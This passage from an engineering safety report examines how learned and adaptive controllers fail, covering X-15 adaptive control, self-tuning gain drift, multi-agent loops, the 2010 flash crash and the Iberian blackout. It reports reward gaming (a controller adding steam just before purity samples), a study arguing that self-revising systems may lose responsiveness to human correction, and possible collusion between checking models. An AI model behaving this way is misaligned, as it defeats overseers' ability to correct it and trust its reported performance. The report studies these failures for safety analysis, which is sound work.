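Butler and Finelli also argue that having several programs vote does not avoid the need for long tests. Suppose three separately written programs control a system, each with a one in a million chance of failing on a given run, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. At one run a second, the chance of system failure is about 10⁻⁸ an hour if the programs fail independently, but it could be as high as 10⁻² if they don't. To show that two programs rarely fail together, testers have to measure another tiny probability,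 which takes as long as before. Three controllers trained on the same plant records are unlikely to fail independently.

This argument seems too strong, since airliners are very safe and nobody tested them for 340,000 years. Engineers also have other evidence, such as good practice and analysis of the design. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining this evidence with test results supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough to meet the most extreme targets. Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability can't work in principle, but do work in practice because of ways of managing reliability that are highly specific to aviation. Aviation's success therefore doesn't by itself justify the same confidence in a refinery.

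### Carrying earlier evidence forward

The 3.0 rule uses only the hours of operation. The owners may also have design reviews, simulator results or experience from a similar column. Bayesian reasoning combines the prior confidence this evidence gives them with new observations, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody has. The conservative version needs only one number and makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

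Call that number θ. It is the owners' confidence, before operation starts, that the controller has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure in its stated use. If it does have such a fault, its failure rate could be anything. Say its chance of getting through a month without failing is u. The chance that it survives the first month and then fails in the second is u × (1 − u), which is never more than 1/4. A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the first month, and a low one is unlikely to cause trouble in the second. The worst case is in the middle, at u = 0.5. After one month without a failure, therefore:

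chance of failure next month ≤ (1 − θ)/θ × 1/4

With θ = 0.9, the limit is 2.8 per cent. After twelve good months, the expression to maximise becomes u¹² × (1 − u), which never exceeds 0.029, and the limit for the thirteenth month falls to 0.3 per cent. The owners could start on a small scale, where they can tolerate a failure, and use each good period to justify slightly bolder use in the next.

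This is much more encouraging than 36 failures a year, but most of the improvement comes from θ. With θ = 0.5, the limit after one good month is 25 per cent. Even 0.5 may be hard to defend for a learned model, because Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate all the errors in such a model. The owners would have to argue that the remaining errors can't be dangerous, perhaps because something outside the model limits its output.

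The reasoning also holds only if somebody notices failures when they happen and next month resembles the earlier ones. A good record from October to March provides little evidence about July, whereas a twelve-month record at least includes a summer.

Above all, the controller has to stay the same. For a new version, the owners must add the chance that the update made things worse. If they estimate that chance at 5 per cent, a year of good operation gives a limit of 5.3 per cent for the next month, nearly all of it from the update. Evidence from an old version is therefore useful only if the owners can show that the new one is very unlikely to be worse, which is hard when it isn't feasible to predict what retraining will change. A controller that learns in operation adds this uncertainty with every adjustment.

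### Simulation

A simulator can supply the hours of testing that a plant can't. A thousand copies of the column, each running 100 times faster than real time, would simulate 300,000 hours of operation in three hours. If the controller never fails in those runs, the formula supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, but only for the simulated column.

Downer applies the problem of relevance to simulations as well as physical tests, and gives the 2011 Fukushima accident as an example. The nuclear plant's designers used an estimate of the largest earthquake likely off the coast to decide how large a tsunami to prepare for. Regulators then assessed the flood defences with models that used the same estimate, so the assessment couldn't reveal that the estimate was wrong. Downer concedes that the design may no longer have matched the best seismology by 2011. This makes Fukushima a weaker example of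 a purely epistemic accident, but it still shows the risk of checking a design with the same assumptions used to create it.

The column's owners would make the same mistake if they trained the controller on a simulator and then tested it on that simulator. If the simulator leaves out dirt in the condenser, neither the training nor the test will cover it. A second simulator, built by different people from different data, would help, though both teams might overlook the same thing. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a dangerous failure cannot show up in the simulator, no number of simulated hours can remove that chance.

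Simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. *Science of Safe AI* describes programs that search for the rare scenarios in which a system breaks its safety requirements. When such a program finds that warm water, high feed and a stuck valve together cause overpressure, engineers can check the scenario against the physics and fix the controller, even if the simulator is imperfect. They learn much less from a search that finds no failures.

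### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range, including inputs that would fall between test points.

The column's small pressure formula shows the idea. With invented values for the parameters, it might be:

pressure = 1 + 0.4 × steam + 0.1 × feed + 0.05 × water temperature

Suppose the steam flow is at most 10 tonnes an hour, the feed at most 20 tonnes an hour and the cooling water at most 30°C. Every term grows with its input, so the highest possible prediction is 1 + 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 8.5 bar. This one sum covers every combination of values within those limits, but it only limits the formula's prediction. If the real condenser is dirty, the real pressure can exceed 8.5 bar.

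Neural networks are harder to check because they are not linear. A common type of unit is off, with an output of zero, until its combined inputs pass a threshold. It then turns on, and its output rises in a straight line. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a formula like the one above. But 10 units have 1,024 possible patterns, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools try to rule out many patterns at once, which can take too long, or calculate limits that hold for all of them, which can be too loose to settle the question.

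According to *Science of Safe AI*, tools in 2025 could prove two main kinds of property. One is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. The other is that inputs within a given range produce outputs within a given range. A popular benchmark for this is ACAS Xu, a family of networks designed to stop uncrewed aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers compare tools on shared problems in an annual competition, but the workshop report still describes severe difficulty with larger networks. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues report the same difficulty in applying the method directly to large foundation models. The difficulty also depends on the property and on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover, so no single network size marks the limit.

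Statistical verification scales better. It samples inputs to show that a property holds with a certain probability. But it can miss rare events, and it relies on assumptions about which inputs are likely, so it has much the same weaknesses as testing.

The column is a good candidate for a proof because its controller can be small and its inputs are physical quantities such as pressure and flow. Properties such as "there is a person near the pump" are much harder to verify in a camera image, because nobody can write them as a formula over pixels. The owners might try to prove that the controller never opens the steam valve further when the measured pressure is above 7.5 bar, whatever the other readings are. A proof would cover readings that do not appear in the plant's records, including warm water and high feed together.

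Verification also suits offline retraining. The proof for one version doesn't apply to the next, but the owners can rerun the same check on a computer instead of waiting years for operating experience. If the controller learned while operating, they would have to finish the check before each adjustment took effect.

Even then, the pressure sensor may be wrong, or the valve may already be open far enough for the pressure to keep rising. The steam-sharing algorithm may also respond in a way the proof didn't cover. Zheng and colleagues stress that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. To choose properties worth proving, the owners must first work out how the controller could cause harm.

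## Analysing how an algorithm that changes itself can fail

The column's owners have chosen a fixed model, but a supplier may still offer them a controller that tunes itself while the column runs, and they would need to know how it could cause harm. The longest record of such controllers comes from adaptive control, in which a second rule keeps adjusting the settings of an ordinary control loop, often only one number. Engineers have flown adaptive controllers since the late 1950s, and one of these controllers contributed to a fatal crash that NASA was still re-examining in 2014.

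### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air, and glide back to a landing. Moving the tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top of such a flight but a strong effect minutes later, in thicker air.

That made it hard to choose the gain, which is how far a controller moves the tail for a given error in the aircraft's motion. If the gain is too low, wobbles die out slowly. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and causes a larger error the other way. The critical gain, above which the wobbles grow, changed throughout the flight.

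One of the three aircraft carried a controller called the MH-96, which searched for the critical gain automatically. It raised the gain until a small, fast oscillation appeared in the control signal, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights with the MH-96. Its designers didn't need to know the aerodynamics accurately, and during re-entry it damped wobbles earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft.

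The method used the size of the oscillation to estimate the right gain, and NASA's engineers found several ways this could fail. Slack in the control linkages absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted above its critical value. The next large movement took up the slack and shook the pilot's controls. Engineers had tried the concept on an F-101 fighter, whose linkages had far less slack, so they noticed the problem only when they connected the new hardware to a full-size ground simulator of the X-15.

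Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise often added to the signal that the MH-96 measured, which lowered the gain, sometimes just when the pilot needed it. Large or rapid commands were worse because they pushed the electronics to the limit of their range, which hid the small oscillation, and the gain rose past its critical value. On two flights the pilot briefly lost control in roll because corrections in pitch were using all the available tail movement.

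### The flight of 15 November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Major Michael Adams's last flight. Adams launched at 10:30:07. One minute later, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required tests of that equipment under flight conditions. Adams reported malfunction lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

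Adams came out of the spin 29 seconds later, in an upside-down dive. After another seven seconds the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces from one limit to the other at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillating surfaces produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the controller off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. But the arcing motor started the accident, and ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. The adaptive controller was therefore the last of several causes.

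Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. That record is somewhat reassuring, but few such vehicles had flown. The aircraft's 64 earlier flights were also weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the 3.0 rule for failure-free hours, 64 flights without a fatal accident rule out only a fatal accident rate higher than about one in 21 flights.

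In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulation to test whether a better controller could have saved the aircraft. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. With the MH-96 controller, the simulation reproduced the slow drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that uses the known limits of the tail's movement to calculate how much of the error arises because a surface has reached its limit, and adapts only to the remainder. With this controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same fault and completed the flight.

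The paper claims that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. This goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption about what the fault did, and the new controller's design describes faults in the same form as the fault used to test it. The simulation also failed to reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The paper does support the narrower point that an adaptive controller should not learn from the effects of a saturated actuator.

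NASA still works on adaptive control. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

### Proofs that leave out part of the plant

By about 1980, control theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers remain stable even when the plant's parameters are unknown. Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then showed that these proofs could mean little in practice, publishing their full account in 1985 as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*.

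Unmodelled dynamics are parts of the plant's behaviour that the designer's equations omit. In the best-known example, the designer assumes that the plant responds with a simple lag of one second, which would keep it stable however strong the feedback is. The simulated plant also has a much faster response that adds about an eighth of a second of lag. Because of this extra lag, once the feedback gain exceeds about 17, the plant oscillates at about 2.6 cycles a second and the swings grow.

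Rohrs and colleagues held the target constant and added a small oscillation at about that frequency to the measured output. The plant followed its target well at first, but the feedback gain rose slowly until the loop became unstable.

With a constant target, the controller's two parameters can compensate for each other, so many pairs of values give nearly the same output. The data therefore don't keep the parameters at sensible values, and a small disturbance can move them a long way without visibly reducing performance. The earlier proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that the designer had included all of the plant's dynamics, which is never quite true of a real valve or sensor.

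Other theorists objected that the test signals were unusually unfavourable and that small changes to the learning rule could prevent the drift. Both objections have merit, and such changes became standard. Dydek and colleagues recount that the field moved away from pursuing performance and towards designs with guaranteed stability.

### A gain that passes its trial and then fails

An illustrative calculation for the column shows how long such a drift can stay hidden. If steam produces more vapour than the condenser can handle, the pressure keeps rising until something changes. Engineers call this an integrating process. Suppose the controller adjusts the steam in proportion to the pressure error, and the effect arrives half a minute late. With k for the gain, the error follows this rule:

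rate of change of error = −k × (error 0.5 minutes ago)

At the edge of stability, the error follows a sine wave of constant height. Its rate of change is another sine wave, a quarter of a cycle ahead. The minus sign shifts the right-hand side of the equation half a cycle ahead, so the delay must shift it back by a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, for the two sides to match. Their heights match only if the wave's frequency, in radians per minute, equals k. The 0.5-minute delay therefore shifts the wave by k × 0.5 radians, and setting this equal to π/2 gives a limit of k = 3.14 per minute. The swings die out if k is below this limit and grow if it is above.

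Suppose the controller also has a learning rule that raises its gain every minute by 0.1 × (measured error)², because errors that persist may mean that the controller is reacting too weakly. Sensor noise will then raise the gain even when the true pressure is exactly right, since squaring removes the sign and positive and negative noise add up instead of cancelling. If noise keeps the mean squared error at 0.01, the gain rises on average by 0.001 a minute, or 0.06 an hour.

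| Time since start | Gain per minute | Gain × delay (limit 1.57) | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1.00 | 0.50 | Stable |
| 12 hours | 1.72 | 0.86 | Stable |
| 24 hours | 2.44 | 1.22 | Stable |
| 36 hours | 3.16 | 1.58 | Unstable |

A 24-hour trial ends with a stable loop and nothing alarming in the pressure record, but about 12 hours later the controller is past its limit. A real loop would reach the limit somewhat sooner, because a higher gain also amplifies the noise. At a gain of 3.3 the swings double roughly every ten minutes, and larger swings raise the gain faster. Few engineers would install a rule that can only raise the gain, but the more sophisticated rule in the Rohrs example drifted for much the same reason.

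The simplest remedy is to cap the gain at 2, which keeps gain × delay from exceeding 1.0 as long as the delay stays at half a minute. If a sticking valve lengthens the delay beyond 0.785 minutes, a gain of 2 is too high. The gain also reaches the cap after about 17 hours and stays there, so the column effectively has a fixed controller and can't use a higher gain even when one would help.

In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues describe this weakness in jet engine controllers. Engineers can derive fixed bounds for a learning controller from a hazard analysis, but an unexpected condition, such as a badly overheated turbine blade, can make those bounds invalid. Changing the bounds while the engine is running may make the controller's output jump. Kurd and colleagues consider it impractical to work out such bounds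 for controllers with several inputs.

Another remedy is a dead zone, where the learning rule ignores errors below some size. If the noise never exceeds 0.3 bar, a dead zone of 0.3 bar stops the drift, but the controller then learns nothing from real errors smaller than that. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, about one reading in 370 still falls outside the zone, and these readings carry the gain to its limit in about 51 days. A month-long trial would therefore miss a fault that a two-day trial would catch without the dead zone.

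Leakage steadily pulls the gain back towards its starting value. Suppose that each minute the gain also loses 0.2 per cent of its distance above 1. The upward and downward changes then balance at 1 + 0.001/0.002, or 1.5, which is safely stable. However, leakage also gradually erases useful adjustments, and the value at which the gain settles depends on the noise. If an ageing sensor becomes twice as noisy, the mean squared error quadruples and the gain settles at 3, just below the limit. At three times the original noise, the gain exceeds the limit.

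Engineers can combine these remedies, but only the cap gives a limit that doesn't depend on sensor noise. If the owners ever accept a self-tuning gain, they should insist on a cap that the learning rule can't change, and they should check the delay during routine maintenance.

### Forgetting, feedback and bad rewards

Learned models have many more parameters than an adaptive gain, and they can fail even when every parameter stays within a sensible range. One way they can fail is by forgetting. When a model learns from a stream of new records, each update fits it to recent conditions and may disturb what it learned from older ones. Suppose a running average gives each new minute of data a weight of 0.1 per cent. After a week of normal operation, the influence of a past pressure upset has fallen to about 0.004 per cent of what it was. Neural networks don't forget this evenly, but the danger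 is similar. Plants spend nearly all their time in normal operation, so a model gets the least new data on the rare cases that matter most for safety.

A common protection is to store old examples and train on them again alongside the new ones. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains this method in a review of robots that learn from their own experience. However, someone has to choose which examples to keep, and the stored examples can't include emergencies that have never happened.

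Small losses also add up. Wei and colleagues give a bound under which the total loss on an old task can be as large as the sum of the losses allowed at each accepted revision. If each revision may worsen performance by up to 1 percentage point, 50 revisions could reduce performance on a rare case by 50 points, even though each one passed its check.

A model that keeps learning also trains on data that its own actions produced. In the column's pressure formula, each tonne per hour of steam adds 0.4 bar and each degree of cooling water adds 0.05 bar. A good controller keeps the pressure level by cutting the steam by 0.125 tonnes an hour for every degree of warming. Because the pressure stays level, the records from periods of constant feed also perfectly fit a formula in which neither steam nor water temperature affects pressure. If the training program is designed to keep parameters small,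 as many are, it will move towards that formula. The controller will then stop cutting the steam on warm days.

The owners could avoid this by making small deliberate changes to the steam, so that the records show its effect separately. These changes reduce product quality somewhat and have to stay well away from the trip setting. Collecting more data without them may not help much. Luo and colleagues report that extra data which robots gather on their own often bring modest gains that level off and can reverse.

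The third failure comes from the reward. Suppose that running the column closer to its trip setting earns the controller one extra unit of reward a day for saved steam, and that the owners have set a penalty of 100 units each time the trip acts. If the riskier setting raises the demand rate from 0.1 to 1 a year, the controller gains 365 units a year and loses 90, so it will choose that setting. Since the trip fails on 0.005 of demands, overpressure now occurs 0.005 times a year, which is five times the tolerable frequency. The penalty would have to exceed about 400 units to change the choice, and nobody could work that out without knowing how the demand rate responds to the setting.

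The measurement used to calculate a reward can also be flawed. If a purity analyser takes a sample every 15 minutes, a controller may learn to add steam just before each sample. In robotics, Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check of whether a grasp succeeded can miss what its sensors don't cover. Training then reinforces the faulty action, and the robot repeats it. If the controller learns in operation, such behaviour can develop in the running plant and raise the reward score, which the owners may be using to judge the controller.

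### Experiments with agents that revise themselves

Experiments from 2026 show how much a software agent's performance can change while the model inside it stays fixed. Wei and colleagues report results by Shen and colleagues on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. One method let the system revise only the agent's written instructions. A second, HarnessOpt, also revised the program that runs the agent, for example how it previews a spreadsheet, checks its output or recovers when a tool fails.

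| Fixed model | Tasks correct before revision | After revising instructions | After revising instructions and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 30% | 66% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 80% | 86% |

The revisions made far more difference than the choice of model. The smallest model with a revised program scored 78 per cent, against 76 per cent for GPT-5.5 with instructions from an earlier method, though the comparison didn't hold costs equal. An assessor who approves an agent because it contains a known, fixed model has therefore learned little about how the agent behaves. The best version still fails one task in seven, and the scores don't show whether the original version got any of those tasks right.

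Another experiment let an agent write its own tools and keep them. In a simulated office job, the agent processed similar spreadsheets from several regions of a company. On the first task, it wrote tools for looking up and summarising data. This cut the number of tool calls from 13 to 3, but the task took 55 per cent longer. By the fifth task, the agent had saved about 23 seconds and 110,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) compared with an agent that wrote no tools. Wei and colleagues note that two reports disagree about the resources the first task used, and that nobody has repeated the runs under matched conditions. Reuse is the important feature for safety because a mistake in a saved tool affects every later task that uses it, possibly long after people have forgotten how the tool arose.

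Revisions can also cause problems in parts that nobody edited. Wei and colleagues point out that a change to shared memory, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs to unchanged components. A safety analysis that covers only the edited file would miss these effects.

The evidence from physical machines is more limited. Luo and colleagues review some studies in which robots improved at their tasks and others in which the system improved how a robot learns. None of the physical studies isolated a gain from a system improving its own ability to improve. Claims that such systems will soon improve beyond their designers' control in a factory or refinery have little experimental support so far, but a single bad revision can make an agent dangerous even without runaway improvement.

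### Treating the update rule as part of the system

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that tests of current behaviour examine the wrong thing, or at best only half of the right one. Future behaviour depends on the learner, which they divide into five parts: what it can represent, how it updates, how it decides which changes to accept, what it remembers and what it treats as reward. They want analysts to show that the learner will stay "teachable", meaning that people can still correct it after any changes it is allowed to make, and that the correction will carry over to new situations.

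Their simplest example is a learner that updates from two sources, the reward for its task and corrections from people. If its own revisions gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections, its performance may stay the same or improve, so ordinary tests show nothing wrong. If that weight halved every month in the column's controller, an operator's correction that once moved the steam valve by 6.4 per cent would move it by 0.1 per cent after six months. The owners could check for this by giving a copy of the controller the same set of corrections each month and measuring how much its valve setting changes.

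Wang and colleagues argue that if corrections tend to lower the reward, a system that selects its own revisions by reward may favour those that make it less responsive to correction, even without anything resembling an intention to resist. They support this with theory and a small synthetic study in which visible competence stayed nearly unchanged while corrections lost their effect. They don't claim to have observed it in a deployed system.

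Neural networks are known to lose some of their ability to learn as training goes on, whether or not they edit themselves, and researchers in continual learning already study how to prevent this. Wang and colleagues accept this, but say that a self-modifying agent differs because it may cause the loss through its own choices, and because each change can make the next one worse.

Most of the failures are probably familiar, as the sceptic says, but that strengthens the practical case for analysing the update rule. The MH-96 never edited its rule for changing the gain. The rule its designers wrote stayed the same for 65 flights, and it still raised the gain when it should have lowered it. Testing the aircraft at any one gain would not have revealed the fault.

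Engineers can apply an existing method, failure modes and effects analysis, by treating the update rule as one more component. In this method, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. For the column's self-tuning gain, they would consider what happens if the error signal disappears, saturates or contains only noise, and whether anything other than a real control error can change the gain. They would also compare the length of the trial with the time the gain needs to reach its limit.

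This analysis is manageable for one gain and one delay. It becomes much harder for a neural network and may be impossible for an agent that can rewrite the rule itself, since it would have to cover every rule the agent might adopt. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) say they believe that systems that can adapt their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open, changing environments. A refinery is more controlled than a public road, but the column's owners still have no reason to use such a system. They should prevent the learning process from altering the reward or the rule for accepting changes, just as they prevent it from altering the limits.

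The column has two algorithms, so even a complete analysis of its controller would cover only one of them. Kurd and colleagues warn that engineers can't consider one adaptive controller independently of the others.

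## Analysing how communicating algorithms fail together

The column's learning controller and the steam-sharing algorithm adjust to each other's requests and allowances, and both may have passed every test engineers ran on them separately. Burton and McDermid call a failure systemic when it comes from interactions among a system's parts, or between the parts and their surroundings. The simplest kind is a loop in which two algorithms keep overreacting to each other.

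### A loop that separate tests miss

Suppose a disturbance raises the column's steam flow by 0.5 tonnes an hour. The sharing algorithm changes the allowance, the controller responds to the new allowance, and so on. In this illustrative calculation, each algorithm moves away from its normal output by the other's last deviation multiplied by a fixed number, the response factor r:

deviation after n exchanges = first deviation × rⁿ

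| Response factor | After 10 exchanges | After 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% of the first deviation | 12% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 2.6 times the first deviation | 6.7 times |

In the column's pressure formula, each extra tonne of steam an hour adds 0.4 bar. If the column normally runs at 7 bar and the trip acts at 8, a factor of 1.1 raises the pressure above the trip setting by the 18th exchange, which takes 18 minutes at one exchange a minute. If that happens four times a year, demands on the trip rise from 0.1 to 4.1 a year. Overpressure then occurs about 0.02 times a year, 20 times the tolerable frequency, although neither algorithm has broken down.

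Suppose an engineer tests the controller against a stand-in that sends a constant allowance, 0.5 tonnes an hour above normal. A controller with a factor of 0.9 moves by 0.45 tonnes and stops, and one with a factor of 1.1 moves by 0.55 tonnes and stops. Both look steady, because the deviation can grow only if the partner responds. Testing the sharing algorithm in the same way would also fail to show whether the deviation grows when the two algorithms are connected.

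The engineer could learn more by recording the factor by which each algorithm multiplies a disturbance. A disturbance that goes round the loop passes through both algorithms, so the two factors multiply. A factor of 1.5 is safe with a partner at 0.6, since the product is 0.9, but not with one at 0.7, where the product is 1.05. The owners therefore can't set a pass mark for one algorithm without also setting one for its partner. For example, if both factors have to stay below 0.8, the product stays below 0.64.

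Even that rule works only for pairs. Suppose the sharing algorithm serves five units, each with a factor of 0.8, and reacts to the sum of their deviations with a factor of 0.8. One round trip multiplies a disturbance by 5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2, so the group would be unstable even though every pair would pass its test. The sharing algorithm's factor has to be below 0.25 to prevent this.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that evaluations of single agents can't predict the hazards that arise when agents interact. That seems too strong for simple controllers, because an engineer can measure each controller's factor separately and multiply them. The claim is closer to the truth for a learned model, whose factor might be 0.6 in normal operation and 1.3 in an unusual state that nobody tested.

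### Conflicting goals, misread messages and shared mistakes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together although they have the same goal. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people don't want them to, such as when trading programs keep prices high.

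A misread message is a clear example of miscoordination. Suppose the controller sends the number 6, meaning 6 tonnes an hour, and a new version of the sharing algorithm reads it as 6 per cent of the boilers' output. If the boilers produce 200 tonnes an hour, the column gets an allowance of 12 tonnes an hour, twice what the controller requested. The 6 is in the right format and looks believable.

Conflict can develop more slowly. Each unit's controller earns reward for its own product, while the sharing algorithm earns reward for saving steam. Suppose engineers retrain the sharing algorithm and it learns to cut requests by a fifth. At the next retraining, the column's controller learns to request a quarter more, which cancels the cut. After five such rounds, the controller requests three times the steam it needs and receives the right amount. Nothing looks wrong until somebody restores the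 original sharing algorithm, which grants the inflated request in full.

Collusion is harder to picture in a plant. It might arise if one learned model checked another and both earned reward for avoiding shutdowns.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table apply them to the steam system.

| Risk factor | Possible form on the steam system |
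|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | The sharing algorithm doesn't receive the column's pressure, so it may raise the allowance at a bad moment |
| Network effects | One wrong boiler reading changes the allowance of every unit |
| Selection pressures | Engineers keep the controller versions that win the most steam, and so favour those that exaggerate |
| Destabilising dynamics | Algorithms that adapt to each other produce growing swings |
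| Commitment and trust | A unit gives up steam now, and nothing ensures that it gets the steam back later |
| Emergent agency | The units together can do something that none of them can do alone, such as overload the boilers with requests that are each within limits |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker who controls one unit's messages can disturb the others |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap, and they assign no probabilities to them. The factors are most useful as prompts for a hazard analysis. Commitment and emergent agency matter much more for agents that negotiate in ordinary language than for two controllers that exchange numbers.

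Much of the experimental evidence also comes from language models. In one test, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then checked with factual questions how much information remained. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, because the model is old and the style changes made errors more likely. But a plant creates the same kind of chain when it lets one agent summarise another's summary of the shift log, so it should give each agent the original log.

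Algorithms can also fail together without exchanging anything. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar underlying models, which would give them the same weaknesses and make them unlikely to fail independently, as with programs that vote. A steam meter that reads 10 per cent low introduces the same error into every algorithm that uses it, and into the trip as well if the trip uses the same meter.

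Faults can spread well beyond the equipment where they began. Judge and Elahi's *Regulation fit-for-complexity* describes a British power cut in August 2019 that followed a lightning strike. The transmission network responded as intended, and just over a million customers lost power for about 45 minutes. But the disturbance also tripped control systems on 60 commuter trains, half of which had to be restarted by a visiting technician. The railway cancelled 371 trains, and the disruption lasted for hours.

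### 4,096 configurations

The sharing algorithm and the five unit controllers make six algorithms. If four versions of each are available, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible configurations. Testing them all at one day each would take more than 11 years, and a fifth version of one algorithm would add another 1,024 configurations.

Testers can reduce the work by covering every pair of versions instead. There are 240 pairs, and fewer than 30 well-chosen configurations can include them all. Testing these would catch a fault that depends on two particular versions, but could miss one that depends on three. The inflated steam requests also show that a version that was safe with its old partners may be unsafe with the new ones.

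The owners would do better to approve one combination of versions and prevent the system from starting with any other. For each release, they would then need to test only the new combination and the one they would return to if it failed. This would not work if the algorithms learned in operation, because no version would stay fixed.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes and then rebounded. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traced the fall to a fund company's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index.

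The company, Waddell & Reed, sold them with an automated program. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reports that such programs can use time, price and volume, but the trader chose a menu option that used only volume. A sale of that size, about $4.1 billion, would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, added to the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the futures fell about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes, traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the share market. The high-frequency programs then rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves.

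That produced a lot of trading volume without many real buyers. Suppose a program sells one contract for every ten traded in the last minute. If other programs double the volume by trading the same contracts back and forth, this program doubles its selling too. The volume figure it receives is accurate, but it no longer measures other people's willingness to buy, which is what the designer assumed it measured.

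About 8,000 securities lost between 5 and 15 per cent. The regulators concluded that interaction between execution programs and trading algorithms can quickly disrupt a market, but they didn't blame the algorithms alone, because the market was already under stress and a person chose the program. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some market participants doubted the official account of the high-frequency trading. The interaction probably amplified and spread a fall that the large sale had started or worsened, and none of this required a learning algorithm.

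Regulators responded with circuit breakers. Exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A pause gives people time to investigate, but a column can't simply pause, because the liquid inside is still hot. Its algorithms therefore need a safe state to move to.

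### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies a combination of causes in which rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

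The mechanism depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded.

Half an hour before the collapse, power flows in Iberia began to oscillate. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the first oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. A second, slower one involved much of the European grid. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected lines within Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts 11 such lines. Both oscillations died out, but each line now carried less power, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Operators had also disconnected some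 shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

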